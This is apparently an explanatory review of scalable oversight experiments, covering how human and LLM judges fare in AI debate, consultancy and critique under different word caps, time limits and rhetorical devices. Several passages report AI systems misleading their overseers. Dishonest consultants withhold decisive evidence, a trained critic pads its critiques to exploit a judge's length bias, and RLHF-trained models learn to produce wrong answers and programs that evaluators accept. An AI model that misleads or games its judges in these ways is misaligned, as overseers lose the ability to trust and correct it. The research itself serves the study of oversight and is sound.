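# Human judges in AI debate, consultancy and critique: how length, time, fatigue and the choice of text or speech affect accuracy

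## How people judge arguments made by AI systems

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. In some of these methods, AI systems present arguments and a person, called the judge, reads or hears them and picks the answer that seems correct. The judge need not be able to work out the answer alone, much as a juror can weigh the testimony of two expert witnesses without being an expert. A large language model in the same role is called an LLM judge.

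The idea of having people judge arguments made by AI systems goes back to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which addressed a weakness in the usual way of training AI on human preferences. Trainers ask people which of a system's actions are good and reward the system accordingly. This works only while people can recognise a good action. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone watching an AI system coordinate a large set of industrial robots may have no idea whether its actions make sense. OpenAI proposed having an AI system point out the flaws in any proposed action and letting a person judge the resulting argument.

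*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop in which two systems debate a question, a human judges the debate, and the verdict sets each system's reward. A verdict can also be a decision to accept a piece of work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The effects of errors probably differ between the two cases. A wrong acceptance does its damage once, but a judge who makes the same kind of mistake over thousands of training verdicts teaches the system to produce whatever triggers the mistake.

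*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using these protocols in production, so nearly everything known about human judges comes from experiments.

### One question under three protocols

Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager wants to know whether a 400-page supply contract lets the supplier raise the price of surgical gloves before 2029. The AI systems have read the contract, which the manager has not read and will not read. The correct answer is no.

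Debate is a protocol in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The debater for "yes" quotes clause 12, which allows a price review every January. The debater for "no" quotes schedule 3, which suspends clause 12 for equipment until 2029. An exchange like this, in which each side speaks once, is called a round. In the next round, the "yes" debater objects that gloves are not equipment, and the "no" debater quotes the definitions page, where "equipment" includes disposable items. The manager has all of this in the transcript, the full record of the arguments, and now only has to decide whether a glove is a disposable item. OpenAI hoped that debate would narrow the dispute in this way until it reached a claim simple enough for a person to judge directly.

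Consultancy is a protocol in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. Suppose the adviser is assigned the answer "yes" and quotes clause 12 to support it. The manager, who is the judge, asks whether anything limits that clause, and the adviser truthfully replies that clause 12 contains no exceptions. Schedule 3 does limit it, but nobody in the conversation has a reason to bring it up. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had similarly failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

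A critique is a written list of faults in an answer, meant to help the judge. Here the manager sees an AI system's answer ("Yes, under clause 12") and, beneath it, a note that the answer overlooks schedule 3. The manager must decide whether the answer is right. The note saves a search through 400 pages, but the manager has to consider that the critic may have invented or exaggerated the fault.

Critique and debate overlap. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model write solutions to mathematics problems and another copy write critiques of them. They call this debate because the critic earned reward whenever an LLM judge rejected the solution, which made it an opponent of the copy writing the solutions.

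### Testing a protocol against known answers

Debate, consultancy and critique are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so experimenters can't use those questions to test whether judges are accurate. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. They also required that the wrong answer be plausible, that the debaters know more than the judge, and that the judge be able to check something. A debate over a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be useless, because nothing they said could settle it.

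Researchers usually meet these conditions through information asymmetry, a test design in which debaters can see a source text that the judge cannot. The best-known experiments take their texts from *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At least half of the questions are not especially difficult, so most debate researchers use the hard subset.

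Pang and colleagues chose that subset by comparing timed and untimed annotators. Five annotators per question first read the question and its four options. They then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, after which it disappeared and they had 5 more seconds to answer. Another three or five annotators per question read the whole passage with no time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the timed annotators got it wrong while the untimed majority settled on a clear answer. Of 6,737 questions, 3,360 qualified. Careful readers can usually answer these questions. When new readers took a sample of them without a time limit, their majority vote was right 89.1% of the time.

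Michael and colleagues used only hard questions about old science-fiction stories, and cut the four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did much the same with AI debaters. In both studies, the judge sees the arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the story. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on that check, because without it a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right. Because the stories are fiction, judges can't rely on general knowledge to choose an answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge initially put the chance that a given answer was correct at between 45% and 55%.

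A judge who picks between two answers at random is right 50% of the time. Consultancy experiments keep this baseline by making the adviser argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believes the adviser, or never does, also scores 50%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, object that this design leaves out a realistic worry, because people who use an AI system generally expect it to be right, and it generally is. In one of their own experiments, the model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a judge who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Judges using a protocol can therefore score well above 50% and still be less accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

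Unaided judges may also score differently from chance, so careful studies measure their accuracy as a baseline. Khan and colleagues showed some human judges only the question and the two answers, and these judges got 60% right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after a debate, and used the first answer as the baseline. They hid no text and asked about little-known scientific and technical developments. They also arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

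That final figure is low compared with the hidden-text experiments, where debate beat consultancy by 84% to 74% in Michael and colleagues' study and by 88% to 78% in Khan and colleagues'. Some of the gap comes from the lower starting point, but the gain over the unaided baseline was also smaller, at about 16 points against 28 for Khan and colleagues. Carro and colleagues, trying to explain why their LLM judges gained so little, suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn something the judge already believes. If that is also true of people, hidden-text experiments somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, since their judges haven't seen the text and have no existing beliefs about it to overturn.

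Two measures recur in this literature. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the answer known to be correct. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge decides 20 cases. In ten of them the judge claims to be 90% sure and is right in seven. In the other ten the judge claims to be 60% sure and is right in six. Judge accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%. The 60% claims are perfectly calibrated, while the 90% claims are 20 points too high. A common summary, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

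$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| = \frac{10}{20}(0.20) + \frac{10}{20}(0) = 0.10$$

Michael and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.11 for final verdicts in debates between humans and 0.17 in human consultancies. Under every protocol, judges were overconfident in the top confidence range. Whoever runs the judging can use calibrated confidence to identify which verdicts to distrust. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts with confidence below 75%, judges were 94% accurate on the 65% of questions that remained.

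### The threshold argument

Irving and Askell argue that good results in an experiment do not show that people can judge real AI debates well enough, because the debaters there may be far more skilled and may have trained on the judge's own verdicts. This is why the judge's condition matters so much.

Training pushes debaters towards whatever wins, which depends on the judge. A judge may be unable to come up with an argument but able to follow it, check it for consistency and look up a fact once told where to look. Such a judge may well be biased, but drops the bias when a debater exposes it. This judge keeps catching misleading debaters, so training favours honesty, and the judge reaches correct answers that were out of reach alone. Another judge may accept anything that confirms a prior belief and refuse to listen to an explanation of why the evidence is bad. The winning strategy is then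 to reinforce that belief, and training produces debaters who are very good at doing so. In both cases debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths or weaknesses. Irving and Askell concluded that debate might work only for judges above some level of ability.

They acknowledged that this was only intuition. The region in between could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not claim to know which side of the threshold people are on.

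Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used a rhetorical device such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using the device, which was wrong as often as it was right. The study included manipulated debates only if they had swayed at least one LLM judge, so the figure doesn't estimate the average effect of such devices. But training a debater would also select for speeches that sway the judge, over far more attempts.

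That experiment shows a weakness in human judges but not whether training would amplify it, since nobody trained a debater on their verdicts. Kenton and colleagues trained one on the verdicts of an LLM judge. In early runs without a word limit, training amplified the effect of the judge's modest length bias, a tendency to favour the longer argument whatever its content. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every case. With word limits, debate protected the judge well, and better than training on the judge's verdict without a critic. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate could make up for it, which suggests that the threshold, if there is one, depends on the protocol as well as the judge.

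It is less clear what "ability" means here. In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates, while GPT-5.2's rose from about 85% to 90%. Both results are consistent with a threshold. But the human judges knew less than either model at the start and gained more than both, so knowing the answers in advance cannot be what puts a judge above the threshold. Skill at weighing an argument is a better candidate, but it is harder to measure.

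### Attention as a design variable

One person's skill at weighing arguments also varies. A judge who would notice a dodged question in a short exchange in the morning may miss it in a long one in the late afternoon. If there is a threshold of skill, the same judge could be above it under some working conditions and below it under others, and the person who sets up the judging chooses those conditions.

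Michael and colleagues read through the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, even though it was on the screen.

Such slips average out over many verdicts only if they are random. Irving's later essay, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separates noise in human answers, which a protocol can overcome by sampling enough answers, from systematic error, which needs other remedies. Limited attention can cause both. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention among the sources of systematic error in human training signals. For example, if judges regularly skim the fourth paragraph, a debater who trains against them will learn to put the weak step there.

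Four factors can affect the judge's attention. Length is the amount of argument the judge has to read or hear. Time is how long the judge has, and who decides when to stop. Fatigue is a decline in the quality of judgments caused by earlier work in the same session or day. Channel is the form in which the judge receives the arguments, such as text, audio or live speech. Debate researchers have varied length and time with human judges, but most of what is known about fatigue and channel comes from other kinds of judging.

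Length, time, fatigue and the choice of text or speech are hard to vary separately. For a trial debate between human experts, Irving and Askell capped the transcript at 3,000 words and asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes. Reading that transcript at 200 words a minute takes 15 minutes. Hearing it read aloud at 150 words a minute takes the full 20, leaving no time to think. A judge with ten such cases would work for about three hours.

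## How many words and rounds to show the judge

Most of the debates that researchers have shown to people are 600 to 1,000 words long, well under Irving and Askell's cap of 3,000. Researchers chose those lengths mainly to suit their experiments, such as by allowing a fair comparison between debate and consultancy, rather than to find the length at which people judge best. A longer transcript has room for more evidence and replies, but it also gives the judge more to misread and a debater more places to hide a weak step.

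### A 900-word debate

Khan and colleagues ran the main early study of people judging AI debaters. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company, trained them, and kept 21. They selected judges by how often they agreed with other judges and how well they explained each verdict. They did not use accuracy because measuring it requires correct answers, which a real overseer doesn't have. The 21 judges returned 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks.

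Each debate had three rounds. The two debaters wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds, so they could attack each other's opening statements in round two and defend themselves in round three. Each argument could have at most 150 words, so the limit for a whole debate was 900. A consultant got 300 words a round, which gives the same total. But the researchers asked the models for 100 words per argument and rejected drafts below 70 or above 150, so a typical debate was probably nearer 600 words.

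In this study, judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate and 78% with consultancy, against 60% unaided. In some sessions the judge could also comment or ask questions after each round. This made no difference to accuracy in debates, which surprised the researchers. They had expected judges to steer the debaters towards points the judges were unsure about.

Two speakers produce more text than one, so debate could have beaten consultancy simply because the judge read more. Khan and colleagues therefore matched the total amount of text, first in a preliminary experiment with 16 questions, and debate still did better.

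Another preliminary experiment is probably the closest to a direct test of length on human judges. It used 32 questions and 578 verdicts. Some judges read arguments of 80 to 110 words, and others read arguments of 300 to 350 words. Khan and colleagues report that accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92% across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters. That makes a large effect of length unlikely, but the range could easily conceal a difference of a few points, since it describes whole experiments and each one used new questions.

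Sixteen of the 21 judges answered a survey before the researchers imposed any word limits. Nine of them (56%) found longer arguments easier to judge, and six saw no difference. Seven (44%) thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said that they usually made up their minds after the first round. These are opinions about ease from a small group. When the researchers later cut arguments to 150 words, accuracy stayed in the same range, so the judges don't seem to have needed the extra words as much as their answers suggest.

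Thirteen of the 16 survey respondents (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes, and the researchers' reading of the wrong verdicts fits this. Judges got 12% of debates wrong, and in 67% of those the honest debater had chosen quotes badly, often leaving out a line that would have settled the question or repeating one from an earlier round. In 25% the judge had misread something or missed key evidence, and in 9% the debate would have confused even an attentive reader (a wrong verdict could have several causes). Poor quotes therefore played a part in about 8% of all debates, and inattention in about 3%. In most of the debates that were judged wrongly, a different quote would have helped more than extra words.

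### What later rounds add

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from one to six, but only with LLM judges. In debate, a strong judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was about as accurate after six rounds as after one, while a weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate after the second round. The best debate results came after one or two rounds. In consultancy, accuracy improved with more rounds, possibly because each round gave the judge another chance to question the consultant.

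They still kept three rounds for human judges, because debaters could not both attack and defend in fewer. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study had also tended to end debates too early.

It is unclear why extra argument would hurt a judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues suggest that the wrong side becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, perhaps because the honest debater fails to find fresh quotes. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate candidate arguments for persuasiveness, the wrong side's ratings fell from round to round. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the ratings set each argument against a dummy reply instead of a real opponent. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system in which models debate the score an essay deserves and an LLM judge sets it. There too, adding a second round sharply reduced the accuracy of the scores.

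Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked a related question in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution.

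They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything. F1 combines precision (how many of the solutions that the judge labelled "correct" really are correct) with recall (how many of the correct solutions the judge labelled that way):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "correct" and "incorrect" labels. If 75% of solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, accuracy is 75%, but macro-F1 is only 0.43, because F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

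Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of debater and judge. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three pairs, although one of those gains halved under a simpler judge prompt, and made no difference in the other two. They then showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first message, without the rebuttals. In the three pairs where debate had helped, the judge reached the same verdict as with the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the score did not measurably change.

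*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where one message from the critic was enough because no reply from the proposer could have changed the result. The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program turned down a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. This occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root, so the root's subtree has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes adds 1. Working alone, the judge ran through the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

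In another case, the critic correctly noted that a program failed when *n* = 0, but the judge drew up a table of checks, included a special case for *n* = 0 that the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection. This was typical of the two pairs in which debate did not help. Another round of argument would not have fixed the problem, because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for one of these pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

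Some of this should also apply to people. When a judge can check an objection in a minute, further argument adds little, whoever the judge is. People can also wrongly treat a critic's confidence as a reason to stop checking. But we can infer very little about human judges from the figure of 94% to 99%. A person reading a second round might lose track of a good objection from the first, or might notice a point they had skimmed the first time. Either would change verdicts in a way that these experiments could not detect.

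The tasks differ too. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments the judge had the whole program to check. A judge who hasn't read the source depends on the debaters for evidence, and some of it comes out only in reply to an objection. In the dispute over surgical gloves, the definition of "equipment" came up only after the opponent had said that gloves were not equipment. A manager who had read only the opening statements would never have seen the line that decided the case. (Khan and colleagues' LLM judges did best after one or two rounds even though they couldn't see the story, so this argument isn't decisive.)

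The critic's incentives may matter most. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer and gained nothing by attacking. It mostly erred by being too lenient, so the proposer had few invented faults to rebut. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, by contrast, the critic earned reward for every rejection, and a weak judge did better with an extra round in which the proposer replied. Elasky and colleagues say their result concerns single verdicts, not training. A single critique therefore looks like a reasonable way to limit the judge's reading when the critic has no stake in the verdict, but the judge should also see a reply if the critic has learned to win.

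### Length as a way of winning

Debaters can also use length to win. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which the same models wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and the LLM judge favoured the longer ones. When the researchers had a model revise its arguments in response to criticism, the revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the revisions or the added length had made the difference. They addressed this by setting strict word limits.

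Whether human judges have the same bias is less clear. Liu and colleagues tested it along with three other rhetorical devices. They had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. Each side gave three speeches, first recounting the facts, then making its accusation, then answering the other side. The judges had not read the stories. To stop them from clicking straight through, the software showed each speech for at least as long as it would take to read at 600 words a minute. These minimum times totalled between 61 and 83 seconds, which implies debates of roughly 610 to 830 words.

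The 369 participants could earn a small bonus by naming the culprit. The researchers excluded another 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. In 64 of the 68 debates, a model rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of the four devices, while the other side's speeches stayed the same.

Side A always spoke first. Liu and colleagues modelled the chance that a judge would choose side A as

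$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *X* is +1 if side A used the device, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. The shift towards the manipulated side is half the difference between the first two cases. The raw figures give nearly the same answer. Judges chose side A 67% of the time when it used a device and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Half of that 17-point gap is 8.5 points, and the model's estimate is 8.6.

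| Device | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring (returning to one opening fact) | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the pooled result is statistically significant. Of the four devices, extra length came closest, with a p-value of 0.052, or 0.21 after correction for testing all four. With about 74 people per device, the experiment would probably have missed any effect much smaller than 11 points. The researchers also found no evidence that the devices differ from each other. The data are therefore consistent with either a sizeable human length bias or none.

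There is a further problem with reading the 11.1 points as length bias. The longer side did not simply pad its speeches. It gave a second reason for its accusation, with new supporting facts, and later a second reason for thinking the other suspect innocent. That took 12 sentences where the ordinary version had eight. A judge who leaned towards the side with two reasons over the side with one was not necessarily being irrational. The real flaw was that only one side had room for a second reason. For whoever sets the word limits, it hardly matters whether the judge likes length or likes evidence, because an unequal allowance would tilt the verdict in both cases. (Length bias may also be weaker when people listen than when they read.)

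Noticing the device may have helped participants resist it. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time. But Liu and colleagues asked participants to name that side after the verdict, and people who have just rejected one side's case may be more likely to call that side biased.

The order of the speeches seems to have mattered more than any device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap. Still, in both pairs of stories about 60% of judges sided with whoever spoke first. Khan and colleagues found that the position of an answer had little effect on people judging debates and a larger effect on people who saw no arguments. Perhaps people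 rely on order when the arguments leave them undecided.

Judges in Liu and colleagues' debates were right only about half the time overall, while Khan and colleagues' judges were right 88% of the time in debates of about the same length. The number of words therefore explains very little of the gap, and the two studies differ in many other ways. Khan and colleagues trained and screened their judges, chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument, and marked quotes that software had checked against the story. Half of Liu and colleagues' manipulated debates helped the wrong side. Among Liu and colleagues' participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding that a good quote matters more than extra argument.

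### Setting the caps

It is easy to give both debaters the same word limit, but models don't keep to it precisely. One of Khan and colleagues' models sometimes overshot by 70 words, so they generated three drafts for every one they needed and discarded those that were too long or too short. Their accepted range of 70 to 150 words still allowed one debater to write twice as much as the other. A narrower range would be fairer but would mean discarding more drafts.

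Equal word caps can favour one side, because a false claim may take fewer words to make than to correct. "Clause 12 allows a price review every January" is eight words. To correct it, the honest debater has to explain that schedule 3 suspends clause 12, that this applies to equipment, and that equipment includes disposable items. Both debaters have enough room at 150 words a turn, but at 30 the honest one would probably have to drop a step. This is a reason not to set the cap very low, even if judges would read shorter turns more carefully.

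Experimenters also have to decide how much debaters can quote. Michael and colleagues gave each debater 750 characters a turn, roughly 130 words, of which at most 250 characters could be quotes. Two debaters could therefore show the judge up to 500 characters a round from a story that averaged 27,700, so revealing the whole story would take about 55 rounds. The limit is needed because a judge who has seen the whole text no longer needs a debate. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates with no limit on quotes. Each side made one statement, since earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. The amount of quoted text stayed about the same as the debaters trained, and Radhakrishnan would have penalised quoting if it had risen sharply.

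Outside an experiment, there is no reason to keep the source from the judge, and the only drawback of a quote is the time it takes to read. Khan and colleagues found that LLM judges were most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. They kept the arguments for human judges because bare quotes are unnatural to read. Any spare words are therefore probably best used for quotes. An opponent is still needed to add whatever a selective quote leaves out. Without one, judges often never see the missing part, which happened in 74% of the consultancies that misled Khan and colleagues' judges.

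A length cap can apply to each turn or to the whole debate. If only turns are capped and the number of rounds isn't fixed, the total length can vary. Michael and colleagues gave consultants twice the debaters' allowance per turn, so that a round had the same maximum length under both protocols. But the judges decided when to stop, and debates were on average 68% as long as consultancies, with 61% as much quoted text. Debate was still more accurate, so the shorter transcripts, if anything, strengthen the result. If debate had been less accurate, it would have been unclear whether the protocol or the shorter transcripts were the cause.

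With a single word budget for the whole debate, a debater could spend more words on the point that turns out to matter. But they might also save most of the budget for the last turn, when the opponent can no longer answer. A separate cap on the final turn would limit this, as would banning new evidence in the final speeches, as Liu and colleagues did.

Three rounds of 100 to 150 words per debater is a sensible setting for a first trial with people, mainly because Khan and colleagues got good results with it. Carro and colleagues also used three rounds, with a word limit. The order of the speakers should be random. The most useful variation to try next is a single round on the same questions, with different judges. If accuracy doesn't fall, each judge can decide more cases in the same time. If it does, the wrong verdicts should show which evidence had come out only in the replies.

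## Time limits and when the judge should stop

A 600-word debate takes three minutes to read at 200 words a minute, but a judge can click through it in twenty seconds. Researchers have tried giving human judges a fixed time for each case, and have also tried letting them ask for more argument until they feel ready to decide. In the main fixed-time experiments, arguments did not make judges any more accurate.

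### Ninety seconds, then five minutes

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from a draft of QuALITY, each with two answers. Professional writers read the stories and wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer, supported by one to three quotes of up to 250 characters. The arguments did not respond to each other.

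The 194 judges, recruited on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, could study the question for as long as they liked before starting a timer that opened the whole story for 90 seconds. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw the quotes, and in a third they also saw both the quotes and the arguments. When the timer ran out, all of this disappeared and they had 30 seconds to answer.

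Quotes from the story made judges more accurate, but adding arguments to the quotes did not improve accuracy further. Parrish and colleagues grouped the results by how they had chosen the wrong answer. Across these groups, judges were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotes, and 68% to 72% with quotes and arguments.

Most judges answered before the timer ran out. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with quotes, and 57 with quotes and arguments. If the writers used their full allowance, the quotes and arguments came to about 380 words, which takes nearly two minutes to read at 200 words a minute. The typical judge would have had to read much faster than that or skip much of the text. Judges who took longer on average were not significantly more accurate.

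In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues also varied the time limit. They began with 60 seconds and raised it to 90 for half the questions after several judges said they had no time to read the arguments. Accuracy barely rose, and at 120 seconds judges did slightly worse than at 90. Longer limits most clearly helped judges who had only the story. The researchers concluded that reading time was probably not what limited the accuracy of judges who had arguments.

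The pay scheme makes that conclusion less secure. Judges earned $0.15 per case plus $0.40 for each correct answer. A judge who spent 60 seconds a case and was right 65% of the time would earn $24.60 an hour, while one who spent 90 seconds and was right every time would earn only $22. A longer limit allowed judges to read more carefully, but they earned less per hour if they did. The researchers considered that people might have rushed at 120 seconds as much as at 60, but they would have expected rushing to vary more from judge to judge.

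These judges also showed a small length bias. For every 10 extra words in an argument, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, compared with judges who saw only the story. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so length was no guide to the truth. (Longer arguments may have contained more evidence, so this could again be partly a preference for evidence.)

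A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges much more time and added a counter-argument by a new writer to each of the original arguments. To choose a time limit, the researchers first ran a pilot without one. The 16 best of 32 freelance judges took a median of 73 seconds over the first arguments and 56 seconds over the counter-arguments. They then took a median of 117 seconds with the story, which they could consult for up to five minutes. Three-quarters of the first judgments took less than 101 seconds, and three-quarters of those with the story took less than 195. These two times add up to just under five minutes, so the researchers set a five-minute limit for each judgment in the main experiment.

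The same 16 judges then gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with the story open both times. They could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made it worthwhile to abstain when less than 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this to 75%. These are the second verdicts:

| What the judge saw | Worth abstaining below | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, leaving out abstentions |
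|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotes | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Story and quotes | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either set of bonuses. The counter-arguments didn't help either. Under the first set, judges who were given arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2% after.

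### Why the arguments did not help

Lack of time is probably not the main reason the arguments made no difference. They still made none in the second study, even though judges had more than three times as long as in the first and the pilot suggests that most could finish in that time.

Michael and colleagues, whose own debates did help judges, offer other explanations. One is that the earlier debates were too short. Nobody had to defend an argument against more than one criticism, so a debater could get away with a weak claim. Another is that the judges could not question the debaters. Neither explanation seems sufficient, because Khan and colleagues' judges were 88% accurate after a fixed three rounds, only one round more than in the two-turn study, and did equally well whether or not they could ask questions.

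The judges' access to the story is a more likely explanation. Judges who can search the text for a few minutes, with the best quotes from both sides already marked, don't need much more help. In the two-turn study, judges who had only the story and the quotes were right in 81% of the cases they decided. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges with this kind of access to the story pay little attention to the arguments.

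The comparison was also demanding because the quotes came from writers on both sides, so the judges without arguments already had much of what a debate provides. Parrish and colleagues in effect tested whether persuasive prose adds anything to a set of good quotes, while the later studies tested whether debate is better than a single adviser or no help at all. The answer could well be no to the first question and yes to the second, especially as Khan and colleagues' LLM judges were most accurate with quotes alone. To separate the explanations, a study would need to hide the story from human judges and compare quotes alone with a full debate.

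The null results are still relevant to real oversight, because the judge can usually look things up. The manager with the 400-page supply contract could search it for "gloves". If five minutes of searching would settle the question, a short list of quotes with page numbers is probably better than a debate. Debate is more useful when the source is too large or too technical for a search to help much.

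### When judges use all their time

In another experiment the time limit does seem to have constrained the judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward model that has learned to imitate human ratings. For questions from QuALITY, 35 evaluators saw the story, one model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to decide. On average they used all three minutes, and reading the whole story would have taken about 20. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

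| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on debate verdicts | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chat ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

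After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but evaluators accepted far more of the wrong ones. In the first case, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The programming results suggest how a short time limit could make this worse. In a pilot, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, including one that passed only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its error was easy to find. A time limit thus affects which checks people make, and training against them can produce errors that those checks don't catch.

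More time might not have helped much. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues did not try other time limits.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in Wen and colleagues' training. The reward model had no access to the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained received such a short extract that GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The model could therefore learn only to be persuasive, not to be right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, gave both models the whole story and switched to a newer language model. The trained model's accuracy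 then rose from 49% to 72%, and the sign of reward hacking (rising reward with falling accuracy) disappeared. Wen and colleagues had told them that they had limited the information deliberately, to mimic real evaluators who cannot see everything.

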